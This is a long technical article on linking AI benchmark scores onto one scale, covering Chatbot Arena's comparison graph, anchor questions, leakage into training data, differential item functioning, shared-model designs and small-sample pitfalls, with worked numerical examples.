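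The researchers then simulated the effect of a lack of connection. They gave seven imaginary models true ratings from 1000 to 1450 and generated 2,000 contests in each of two designs. In the dense design, any two models could meet, and Chatbot Arena's code recovered the true order. In the other design, they restricted which models could meet to disconnect the graph, and the code put four of the seven models in the wrong places.

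The second result follows from the argument about separate parts. If no contests join two groups, the data cannot determine how the groups rank against each other, and more contests within each group would not help. The simulation does not show that Chatbot Arena's graph had separate parts. The researchers lacked the site's complete voting records and say only that removing many models could disconnect the graph. Retiring a model stops new votes on it but does not necessarily delete old ones. If the operator keeps the old votes, a chain of overlapping generations can still connect a 2023 model to a 2026 model, but each step adds resistance.

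Old votes can also mislead because the questions change. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues ran 2,000 contests among four models while the mix of tasks shifted from one type to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. In an even mix of the two, B would win 55% of their contests. When D retired halfway through, its record came mostly from tasks that suited B, and the final ranking of all four models changed. The graph was connected throughout. Effective resistance would not have revealed the problem, because it measures random error on the assumption that the models' relative strengths stay the same.

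Arena disputed several of the paper's other claims, especially those about private testing before release, but did not address the simulation of a disconnected graph in its reply. It promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones.

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public list records every model retired from its head-to-head contests. Arena may retire a model because the public can no longer use it, because a newer model in the same series exists, or because several companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones. None of these grounds depends on how much the model contributes to the graph. Singh and colleagues had recommended retiring the bottom 30% of models within each license category, partly to preserve connectivity. Their rule would spread retirements more evenly, but it could still remove a model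 that provides an important link between groups. Before retiring a model, an operator could calculate how much less precise future comparisons would be without it.

Other parts of the policy do help keep the graph connected. Every contest includes at least one public model, so an unreleased model always meets models already on the site. A public model also needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. The April 30 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentions showing new and leading models more often. Both versions say that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena chooses the pairs. That can be true only for models that the votes connect, because reweighting can make existing votes count for more but can't add votes between groups that never met.

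Oyarhoseini and colleagues took a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and deleted the most influential model along with all its votes, 6.2% of the total. The ranks of 28 models changed, by as many as ten places. Across their seven datasets, a model's connectivity was the strongest predictor of how much its removal would matter. On MT-Bench, a much smaller set of chatbot comparisons, deleting the most influential model removed 30% of the votes but changed no ranks. Deleting a model is harsher than ordinary retirement because it also erases the model's past results.

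The same study found that deleting five carefully chosen votes was enough to change the top model in the Chatbot Arena data. This was partly because the leading models' scores were so close that a small change could reverse their order. Reversing an order by more than the margins of error took about thirteen times as many changes, on average across the study's datasets. Even by this stricter standard, deleting 19 votes reversed the order around 22nd place in the Chatbot Arena data. Random changes to the votes had almost no effect on the overall ranking.

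Arena publishes its ranking code but only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can examine only part of its graph. That part can still show that two models are strongly connected. Han and colleagues use Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, under which adding votes to a graph can never increase the effective resistance between two models. If the public votes connect two models strongly, the full set therefore connects them at least as strongly. A weak connection in the public votes is little evidence of a weak connection in the full set, because the unpublished votes may connect the models much more strongly.

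## Linking tests through shared questions

Two benchmarks can have questions in common even if no model has taken both. Psychometricians call a question that appears in two tests and serves to link them an anchor item. Suppose older models took test X, newer models took test Y, and each test mixes its own questions with the same block of anchors. If the newer models do better on the anchors, they are probably stronger. If both groups do equally well on the anchors but the newer models do worse on the rest of their test, the rest of Y is probably harder than the rest of X. A total score mixes these two effects, and the anchors separate them. (Shared models can do the same job, as in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), where one set of models joins separate subsets of a large question bank.)

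### The mean-sigma method

An analyst first fits the two-parameter formula, σ(a(θ − b)), to each test separately. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so every anchor gets two difficulties, one on X's scale and one on Y's. If the anchors are equally hard for both groups of models, the two sets of difficulties differ only because the scales do, apart from estimation error. A straight line then converts one set into the other. The mean-sigma method finds that line by applying the mean-and-spread formula to the anchors' difficulties, which gives a slope A and a shift B:

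A = SD(bY) / SD(bX)

B = mean(bY) − A × mean(bX).

The same line converts abilities, so θY = AθX + B. Item slopes are divided by A, so aY = aX / A. If the analyst has fixed all item slopes at 1 on both tests, they only have to estimate the shift, B.

The table gives an example with three anchors. In the last column, the answer to the hardest anchor has leaked into the newer models' training data, so they solve it more often than expected for their ability, and it looks easier on Y than it should.

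| | On X | On Y | On Y after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy anchor | −1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Medium anchor | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Hard anchor | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Slope A | | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| Shift B | | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Ability of 1.5 on X converts to | | 1.7 | 1.07 |

The older model's ability of 1.5 becomes 1.2 × 1.5 − 0.1, or 1.7, without the leak and about 1.07 with it. On a Y question with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, the model's predicted chance of success falls from 67% to 52%, although nothing about the model has changed. The newer models' abilities on Y's scale stay the same, so they all gain 0.63 relative to this older model.

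The leak moved the hard anchor by 0.6, and the error at an ability of 1.5 is slightly larger than that. In this example, the leak was in the hardest question and changed the slope as well as the shift, so the error grows with a model's ability. An older model with an ability of 0 loses 0.2, and one with an ability of 3 loses 1.05.

### Matching curves instead of difficulties

The mean-sigma method ignores the items' slopes and gives a badly estimated difficulty as much weight as a precise one. Two alternatives compare the anchors' whole curves, meaning the predicted chance of success at each level of ability. Let Pj(θ) be the curve for anchor j from the fit to Y, and let P*j(θ) be the curve from the fit to X after conversion with some trial values of A and B. The Haebara method looks for the A and B that minimize

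Σj [Pj(θ) − P*j(θ)]²,

added up over a range of abilities. The Stocking-Lord method minimizes

[Σj Pj(θ) − Σj P*j(θ)]²

over the same range. It matches the expected number of anchors solved, so a gap on one anchor can cancel an opposite gap on another. Haebara counts both gaps.

These methods can reduce the error caused by the leak in the example. Suppose all three anchors have a slope of 1 on X and 0.83 on Y, and the analyst weights abilities on Y's scale by a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After the leak, Haebara converts 1.5 to about 1.3 and Stocking-Lord to about 1.4. Both results are closer to the correct 1.7 than mean-sigma's 1.07, because these methods also use the slopes to estimate the unit and the leak in this example didn't change the slopes, though a real leak might.

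Replacing the squares with absolute values would help more. The Haebara criterion would then match the two clean anchors exactly, leave the whole gap on the leaked one and return 1.7. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) use a smooth version of this criterion for the Duolingo English Test, whose stock of questions changes constantly. They also give more weight to anchors with more responses. Because the link is itself an estimate, they solve for it 200 times for each period they link, using a different plausible set of item difficulties and slopes each time, and include the resulting spread in the final margins of error.

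### Joint fits and fixed anchors

An analyst who has the individual responses can instead fit both tests at once, estimating a single difficulty for each anchor. This is called joint, or concurrent, calibration. The anchors connect the comparison graph.

With joint fits, every new test added to a leaderboard changes the estimates for old questions and models, so published scores change even when no one has retested anything. Fixed-parameter calibration avoids this by keeping the anchor questions' difficulties and slopes at their earlier values. The new fit estimates only the new questions and models.

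The methods can give very similar answers when the anchors are good. Jewsbury and colleagues calibrated four quarters of Duolingo data separately, linked them, and compared the results with a single fit to the whole year's data. Each quarter had tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. The two sets of question difficulties correlated at 0.998, and the logarithms of the slopes correlated at 0.991.

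AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues simulated a leaderboard that adds benchmarks one at a time, using stored results from 395 models on six benchmarks. They kept a set of anchor questions from each benchmark and used a model's answers to them to predict its full score. With 100 anchors per benchmark, predictions from fixed-parameter calibration were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The predicted ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with the full results, the same as for joint calibration. Averaging scores on 100 random questions gave 0.91, so most of the accuracy came from asking enough questions. With 25 questions, the gap widened, with correlations of 0.88 for fixed-parameter calibration and 0.82 for random questions.

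The simulation added benchmarks in random order, not in the order in which developers could have trained on them. It therefore shows that fixed anchors work about as well as a joint fit on stable questions, but it doesn't test what happens when an anchor leaks into training data. Leaks are especially a problem for fixed parameters, because the fit cannot revise an anchor's old difficulty when the question becomes unusually easy for new models.

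### Detecting an anchor that has changed

The leaked question in the example shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another of equal ability. A difference in success rates alone is not DIF, since the newer models may solve an item more often because they are better. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the log-odds of success for the second group in a form equivalent to

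a(θ − b) + δ + γθ,

where δ is an advantage that is the same at every ability and γ makes the advantage depend on ability. An item has no DIF if both are zero.

Several statistical methods can detect such differences. The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the two groups' odds of solving the item within each band. Logistic regression predicts success on the item from the total score, the group and the product of the two. The product term makes it possible to detect an advantage that changes with ability. Item response methods fit the item once with the same parameters for both groups and once with separate parameters for each, then check whether the separate fit is much better.

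All of these tests use the other items to identify models of equal ability. If some of those items have also changed, the comparison is distorted. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items. Three are equally hard for both groups, and the fourth and fifth favor the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If an analyst wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor, its advantage is set to zero. The three equally hard items then appear to disfavor the second group by 0.8 logits each, and that group's average ability rises by 0.8. The new numbers predict the same responses as the old ones, so no amount of data can show which set is right.

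As with unconnected groups of models, the data leave one constant undetermined, here the amount to add to a group's abilities and subtract from all its item advantages. The data can show that two anchors have moved relative to each other, but not which one moved.

The three anchors in the earlier example have the same problem. After the leak, they no longer lie on one line, so something is wrong, but any two of them fit a line perfectly. An ability of 1.5 converts to 1.7 with the easy and medium anchors, 0.8 with the medium and hard ones, and 0.95 with the easy and hard ones. Identifying the right pair requires knowledge from outside the data, such as the discovery that the hard question had appeared on a public website.

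Most screening methods therefore assume that the majority of anchors are stable. Wallin and Huang show that when all slopes are equal, choosing the constant that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects sets the median effect to zero. In the five-item example, the median effect is already zero, so the method recovers the correct answer. If three of the five items had leaked and gained 0.8 logits each, the median would be 0.8, and the method would treat the leaked items as normal and the two clean ones as unusually hard.

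Purification is a common procedure that starts with all the anchors, removes those that fit the link worst, and refits the link. Jewsbury and colleagues remove the 10% of anchors farthest from a provisional mean-sigma line, and do this at most five times. Wallin and Huang warn that such a procedure can end with the wrong set of anchors, because each round evaluates the items using the anchors kept in the previous round.

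Screening based on the anchors' agreement can't detect leakage if all the anchors leak to the same degree. If all three anchors in the example looked 0.6 easier on Y, they would still lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.2, but the shift would be −0.7. An ability of 1.5 would then convert to 1.1 instead of 1.7.

### Reuse exposes the anchors

An anchor question can link tests only if it is reused, and reuse is a much bigger problem for AI benchmarks than for school exams. An exam board can keep its anchors secret and give them to students who have never seen them. AI developers, however, train models on huge amounts of text, which can include published benchmark questions, their answers and discussions of both. Each reuse gives a question more chances to enter the training data. Replacing exposed questions solves that problem but removes the link to the old scores.

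Keeping anchors private reduces the risk, although testing a model through its developer's service still reveals the questions to that developer. A test's owner could also keep some anchors in reserve and use them only occasionally. If the reserve anchors give a different link from the regular ones, the regular ones have probably leaked.

Outsiders can rarely make such checks, because DIF tests need each model's result on each question and most leaderboards publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 older models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro, a version meant to be harder. Yet the newer models scored higher. This could be because they were better, because of contamination, or because MMLU-Pro had already become too easy, and readers can't tell which from the totals. The paper's archive,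 OpenEval, collects more than 10.7 million individual results from 444 models.

### An audit of ten anchor benchmarks

Zhu (2026) tested the anchors of a large capability scale in *The Price of Intelligence*. The paper estimates how fast AI prices fell for a given level of capability, so it needs one scale for models from different years. Its anchors are whole benchmarks instead of single questions, but they work in the same way. Zhu fitted ten anchor benchmarks first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while placing the other benchmarks and all 782 models on the same scale. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from models released before July 1, 2024, and at least ten from models released after it. The newer models' scores also had to be reasonably spread out.

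The most direct test for leaks compares models released before a benchmark's publication with models released after it, since only the later ones could have trained on the published questions. Zhu had planned this as the main test, but seven of the ten anchors had almost no models from before publication. MMLU had none, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had 7 scores from before its publication and 248 from after. The comparison can't be made for these seven unless someone finds and tests more models that predate the benchmarks.

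The backup test compared models grouped by release year and checked whether an anchor was easier for one group than that group's overall capability would predict. It accounted for scores bunching near 100%. Nine anchors had enough data, and the test flagged six: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

The flags are consistent with contamination but don't prove it. Models from different years also differ in training methods, and a change that helped with one kind of question more than another would produce the same flags. The source of the scores may also be a cause, because developers reported 40% of the scores on the anchors and 19% of those on the other benchmarks.

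The four anchors that the backup test did not flag may not be sound either. The direct test flagged all three that it could examine: WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons. For OTIS Mock AIME, the difference appeared only after the allowance for bunching, so that result depends heavily on the statistical model. MATH Level 5 is the only anchor that neither test flagged, but the direct test couldn't examine it. By Zhu's measure, MATH Level 5 became saturated in 2025, when at least half of the strongest models scored within five points of the maximum, so it does little to distinguish frontier models.

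Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six anchors that the backup test had flagged. The ranking of 496 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. The distances between models changed much more, and the estimated fall in prices depends on those distances. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, removing the six anchors changed the estimated fall from 59% a year to 32%. The method chosen in advance, which allows for uncertainty in the capability estimates, gave a smaller change, from 40% to 29%, and the margin of error for that change includes zero.

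The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the anchors are sound. The models span several years and differ so much in ability that even a distorted scale would put most pairs in the right order. Measuring how far one frontier model leads another also requires accurate distances between their scores.

### Translations and model families

A translated question is a possible anchor because its content stays the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in November in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They ran 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

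To put each language on the same scale as English, the researchers anchored the scale on the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then tested the remaining questions for DIF. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, an average of 48.3% of these questions on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. A shift of 1.14 logits turns a 50% chance of success into 76% or 24%.

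Fewer questions changed in difficulty between related languages. On Global MMLU, the share that changed was 21% for Spanish and 69% for Swahili. Questions could also keep the same order of difficulty across languages even when their difficulties shifted. Those in scientific subjects kept their order better than others did, but the category for science, technology and mathematics had the largest share of significant shifts in difficulty, at 45%.

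The exact percentages depend on the anchors, which the researchers chose from the same data they then tested. If the anchors had shifted together in one language, the analysis would have attributed the difference to the other questions. Even so, the shifts are so large and uneven that anyone linking tests through translated questions needs to check each language separately, and probably each question.

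DIF can also depend on a model's developer or family. In a September study, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined five benchmarks and the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They looked for questions that favored one family after allowing for differences in several kinds of ability. They kept the half of each benchmark's questions that showed the least favoritism, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. To keep the comparison fair, they chose the questions using models from one set of owners and scored models from another.

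The overall rankings hardly changed, but models with similar scores often switched order. Among pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% switched on four of the benchmarks. Any shorter test reverses some close pairs by chance, so the researchers also measured reversals on random halves with the same mix of questions. On those four benchmarks, the reversal rates were 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points higher than the typical rates for the random halves. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the two rates were about equal.

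No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the results don't show a general bias toward one developer. The low-DIF questions aren't necessarily a better test, since a family may be truly stronger at the skill a removed question measures. A different statistical method also reduced the excess to between 7.5 and 23.1 points.

Zheng and Yang used their selected questions for scoring and did not link any tests, but the finding also matters for links. If most models on X come from one family and most models on Y from another, any question that favors one family will shift the link. When models are a point or less apart, the choice of anchors could determine which one scores higher.

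### How many anchors, and how difficult

A common rule of thumb in educational testing is that anchors should make up at least a fifth of a test, or about 30 questions if the test is long. More anchors make the link more precise. Suppose each anchor's difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 logits on each test, the errors are independent, and only the shift is unknown. The standard error of the shift is then

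√((0.3² + 0.3²) / n),

where n is the number of anchors. Three anchors give a 95% interval of about 84 Elo points either way, 20 anchors give 32 points, and 100 give 14.

This calculation assumes that the anchors have no DIF. Random DIF that averages to zero widens the interval, but adding anchors still narrows it. Leaks don't average out, because they nearly always make questions easier for the newer group. If a fifth of the anchors have leaked and each looks one logit easier, the average shift is wrong by 0.2 logits, or 35 Elo points, whether there are 20 anchors or 2,000. A larger set mainly makes the analyst more likely to notice the leaked questions and to have enough clean ones left after removing them.

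The number of reference models also matters, because their answers determine the anchors' difficulties. Habba and colleagues needed about 100 for reliable results on their six-benchmark collection, where results with 25 were unstable, but 25 were enough on the subjects of MMLU.

Anchors should also cover the range of abilities being compared. If they are all of medium difficulty, small errors in their estimated difficulties produce large errors in the slope. Suppose the three anchors in the first example had difficulties of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 on X, and the hardest one was estimated to be 0.1 too easy on Y. An ability of 1.5 would convert to 1.31 instead of 1.7. With the original anchors at −1, 0 and 1, the same error would give 1.59.

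Habba and colleagues compared anchors spread across the range of difficulties and slopes with anchors chosen because they separated strong models from weak ones most sharply. The second set covered a narrower range and produced substantially larger errors. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends the same breadth when linking benchmark versions, with anchors from across the old score range and models from several families.

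Frontier models need harder anchor questions, because a model may solve every existing one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes one way to extend the range. When a model is too strong or too weak for the existing anchors, a search program generates new questions that the model solves about half the time. A fixed panel of reference models then answers these questions to place them on the old scale. The method needs reference models that can solve some of the new questions.

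## Linking tests through models that took both

An analyst can link two benchmarks that share no questions if some models took both. The analyst estimates those models' abilities separately on each benchmark's scale, then compares the two sets of estimates to find how the scales relate. In psychometrics, where the test-takers are people, this is called the common-person design.

The table gives an example with six shared models. The abilities are in logits and come from a separate fit to each test.

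| Shared model | Ability on X | Ability on Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.6 |

*Equating and linking tests*, a Winsteps guide for users of its program for fitting item response models, describes the procedure. The analyst plots the models' abilities on one test against their abilities on the other and draws a line whose slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations. A slope close to 1 means the scales differ only by a shift. In the example, the standard deviations are equal, so the shift is the average difference, 0.6 logits. If the slope were far from 1, the analyst would apply the mean-sigma formula to the abilities, as is done with the difficulties of anchor items.

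Suppose model P took only X and has an ability of 1.2, while model Q took only Y and has an ability of 1.5. P's ability converts to 1.8 on Y's scale, which puts P 0.3 logits, or 52 Elo points, ahead of Q.

The guide recommends at least five shared test-takers, spread across the range of ability, and suggests considering dropping any that lie far from the line. Dropping model 4 would lower the shift to 0.48 and P's lead to 0.18 logits. The grounds for such a large change are weak, since model 4's difference is only 1.5 standard deviations from the average.

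The scatter around the line also shows whether the two tests rank the same models in the same way. Masters (1985) points out this advantage in *Common-person equating with the Rasch model*. He put 14 forms of a reading test with no items in common on one scale twice, first using item difficulties and then using people's abilities. The results were equivalent for practical purposes.

### Why random groups are not an option

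Testers of people have a further design, which needs neither shared questions nor shared test-takers. The table compares it with the other two.

| Design | What must hold | Main difficulty with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | The shared questions are equally hard for both groups | Questions leak into training data |
| Common persons | Shared models have the same relative strengths on both tests | Few models took both, and many are related |
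| Random groups | Chance alone decides who takes which test | Nobody assigns models to benchmarks by chance |

*Equivalent (Random) Groups* explains that randomly assigning students to form X or form Y should make the two groups equally able, so any difference in their scores comes from the difficulty of the forms. The *equate Package Vignette* warns that without equivalent groups, differences in ability distort the estimated difference in difficulty.

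A testing agency can draw a random sample of the students in a school system, but there is no comparable population of AI models. A few companies build the frontier models, other developers publish thousands of modified copies of open ones, and developers and leaderboard operators choose which benchmarks to run on each model. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for models with downloadable weights. They describe this population as "a leaderboard rather than a designed sample".

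An evaluator could still randomly assign half of 100 models to each test, but having 50 models take both would estimate the shift more precisely with the same number of test runs. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, random assignment would give a standard error of about 35 Elo points. If the differences between each model's two results have a standard deviation of about 0.4 logits, as in the first table, having 50 models take both tests would give a standard error of about 10 points.

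Shared models also allow a new benchmark to keep all its questions private, since none of them has to appear in an older test. Leaked answers can still distort the link. Suppose Y is new, but the six shared models trained on X's published answers, which raised their abilities on X by 0.5 logits relative to models that did not. The shift then falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Models with the same advantage on X still convert correctly, but if P never saw the answers, it converts to 1.3 instead of 1.8.

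### A complete bridge within one benchmark

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses the common-person design on a large scale. The paper introduces ATLAS, a system that chooses each question based on a model's earlier answers and stops once the estimate of the model's ability is precise enough. ATLAS requires the difficulty, slope and guessing floor of every question in advance, which the researchers estimated from the Open LLM Leaderboard's records for five benchmarks.

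Fitting thousands of questions at once would have taken too much computation, which by the paper's estimate grows with the cube of the number of questions. So the researchers divided each benchmark into blocks of at least 100 questions and fitted each block separately. By the same estimate, splitting the 5,600 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, into 50 blocks cuts the computation by a factor of about 2,500.

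Each block then had its own zero and unit. The researchers had kept only models that had answered every question, so the same models appeared in every block and could link them. They put the blocks on one scale by applying the mean-sigma method to these models' abilities.

The number of shared models ranged from 3,467 for HellaSwag to 4,680 for WinoGrande, and the number of blocks from 6 to 50. With the finished scale, ATLAS needed an average of 41 HellaSwag questions to estimate a model's ability, and its estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 questions by an average of 0.157.

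This case is very favorable for linking because every model took every block, and the blocks come from a single benchmark with one style of question. Its success is little evidence that a handful of models could link two unlike benchmarks. Other results in the same paper suggest that would be much harder. When the researchers split GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, into random halves, the two ability rankings had a correlation of 0.993. The correlation between rankings from GSM8K and from the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU was 0.738, although both test mathematics at about the same level.

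### How many shared models a link needs

When only the shift is unknown, it is an average over the shared models, and its standard error is

s / √n,

where n is the number of shared models and s is the residual spread, meaning the standard deviation of their differences around the link. In the example, s is 0.4 logits and n is 6, so the standard error is 0.16 logits, or about 28 Elo points. With 25 shared models it would be about 14 points, and with 100 about 7.

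Six models are also too few to estimate the spread well, and allowing for this widens the shift's 95% interval from ±56 to ±73 Elo points. P's 52-point lead over Q is therefore too small to show which model is better, even before counting the errors in their own ability estimates.

Longer tests do not remove this error. The residual spread has three sources:

s² = τ² + eX² + eY².

Here eX and eY are the measurement errors on the two tests, and τ is the model-by-pool interaction, the part of a model's advantage that exists in one pool and not in another. More questions reduce only the measurement errors. Suppose each test has 100 questions that the models solve about half the time. The measurement errors then account for 0.08 of the total variance of 0.16, and the interaction accounts for the rest. With unlimited questions, the standard error for six shared models would fall only from 28 to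 20 Elo points. Adding six more shared models instead would reduce it by the same amount.

The ATLAS correlations show how much the interaction can matter. If we treat them as ordinary correlations between abilities with equal spreads, the residual spread is about 0.12 standard deviations between the two halves of GSM8K and 0.72 between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics. The second link would need about 37 times as many shared models to be as precise as the first.

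Adding shared models makes the average conversion more precise, but not necessarily accurate for each model. With a residual spread of 0.4 logits, a model's converted ability would typically differ by about 69 Elo points from the ability estimated if it had taken the other test, even if thousands of shared models had determined the shift exactly.

The error is larger still when the analyst must also estimate the slope. The standard error of the link is then roughly

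s √(1/n + d² / ((n − 1)v²)),

where d is the distance between a model's ability and the shared models' average, and v is the standard deviation of the shared models' abilities. If v is one logit, a model two logits above the average has a link error of about 68 Elo points with six shared models and 32 with 25. Frontier models are often in this position, because the models that took both tests tend to be older and weaker.

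Short tests can also distort the slope when the shared models are similar in ability. Suppose the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits on both tests, but X has 30 questions and Y has 1,000. Measurement error inflates the estimated standard deviation to about 0.47 on X but only 0.31 on Y. The mean-sigma slope would then be about 0.65, when the correct value is 1.

Published links between benchmark versions are often based on very few models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* examines two links, one with six shared systems and one with seven, and calculates that they could reliably detect a slope different from 1 only if the difference was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, if their scores were as noisy and as spread out as those in the existing links.

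Zhu, whose capability scale combines results from many benchmarks, draws no conclusion from the correlation between two benchmarks if they share fewer than 20 models. The only negative correlation in Zhu's comparison is between GSM8K and a recent mathematics benchmark, which share 11 models. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of 11 models would still give a negative correlation about 19% of the time.

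### Many shared models, different abilities

Two tests that measure different things cannot be put on one scale, even if every model took both. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted eight safety benchmarks separately and compared the ability estimates for 134 models with complete results on all eight. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and the estimates from the two had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77.

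The mean-sigma formula ignores correlations, so it would convert an ability one standard deviation above average on HarmBench into one standard deviation above average on OR-Bench-Hard. But a model with that HarmBench ability would, on average, score about 0.7 standard deviations below average on OR-Bench-Hard. Adding more shared models would make the conversion more precise but would not correct this error.

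Capability tests usually agree much better than this, but they can still measure more than one ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) ran 65 models from 26 organizations on all 163 of its tasks, which came from 27 datasets, and used the same software throughout. A formula that gave each model several abilities predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks better than a formula that gave each model one. The several-ability formula's average error was below seven percentage points after 16 questions. The main analysis leaves out models built for extended reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about current frontier models.

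Small differences between abilities can matter when someone is choosing among the best models. Paquin and Jain estimate a correlation of 0.965 between models' abilities on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU and their abilities on the other questions. But someone who picked the top 50 models by overall score would miss about 22% of the models with the best science and mathematics scores.

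### Related models are not independent test-takers

The formula s / √n assumes that each shared model's difference between the tests is independent of the others'. AI models often violate this assumption because many are modified versions of the same base model, so they share its training data and probably many of its strengths and weaknesses. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models included 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Krumdick and colleagues note that most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard come from a small set of base models.

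If 25 shared models come from five families of five, and half of the variance in their differences is common to the whole family, they provide as much information about the shift as about eight independent models. When the differences have a spread of 0.4 logits, the standard error is 24 Elo points, compared with 14 for 25 independent models. Adding more models from the same five families could not reduce it below 22, but adding five models from a sixth family would reduce it to 22.

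Random splits can hide this problem. Paquin and Jain divided their models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated question difficulties separately in each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992, but both groups probably included models from the same families, so the result does not show how well the estimates would apply to a new family.

The ATLAS researchers ran a more demanding test on ARC, a set of science questions. They left all 321 models of the Mixtral family out of the fit and used ATLAS to estimate their abilities. Under the strictest stopping rule, the average error was 0.091, compared with 0.084 when they held out models at random. The question estimates therefore carried over well to that family, though the fit still included 3,296 other models.

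### Models that change or disappear

Students who take two tests may tire or learn something from the first, so testers often use what Moses calls a counterbalanced design, in which half the students take the tests in the opposite order. An AI model that starts each question in a fresh session does not tire or remember the previous test, so an evaluator can run it on as many benchmarks as the budget allows, in any order.

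Linking works only if both benchmarks test the same model. Providers can change the model behind a service without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues developed a check that compares a service's answers with earlier answers from the model it is supposed to offer. The check cannot require a perfect match, because even an unchanged service does not reproduce its answers exactly.

For agents, the scaffold has to stay the same too, so Stanford AIMS Lab treats the combination of model and scaffold as the test-taker. In one analysis, *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from agent benchmarks, keeps only the highest-scoring agent for each model on each benchmark. A model may therefore have used different scaffolds on two benchmarks, and part of its apparent change in ability could come from the change of scaffold.

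The same analysis shows that agent results are sparse. It includes 28 benchmarks with results from at least five models, but only nine with results from at least 15. Even two benchmarks with 15 models each may have few or no models in common.

Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody else can run it on a benchmark published later. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and run it on later benchmarks, but these models may be missing from important tests. Among the 62 systems sampled in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, 26 closed models had a time-horizon score from the evaluator METR, but none of the 35 open-weight models did.

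### Small samples and sparse tables

A link can be no better than the ability estimates it connects, and these may be unreliable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four tools for fitting such estimates, using simulated data based on six benchmarks and covering 18,000 conditions. AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers than the exams for which psychometricians designed the standard tools, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Tools that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

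ATLAS largely avoids both problems by dividing the questions into blocks and using thousands of models. The researchers removed the very weakest models to bring the abilities closer to a bell curve. A comparison of a few dozen frontier models does not have such a large pool of models to draw from.

If a question happens to separate a small group of models perfectly, the fit can give it an almost unlimited slope. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves and fitted each half separately. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 38% of their slope in the other. Adding priors raised this to 76%.

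When models have answered different questions, plain averages can rank them less accurately than a formula that fits the data imperfectly. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight cybersecurity products and six types of attack, with results missing for a third of the product-attack pairs. One weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best one faced mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by average success correlated at 0.809 with the true ranking and put the third-best product first. The two-parameter formula recovered the true order. Across 150 other combinations of missing data and differences in difficulty, its average correlation with the true ranking never fell below 0.993.

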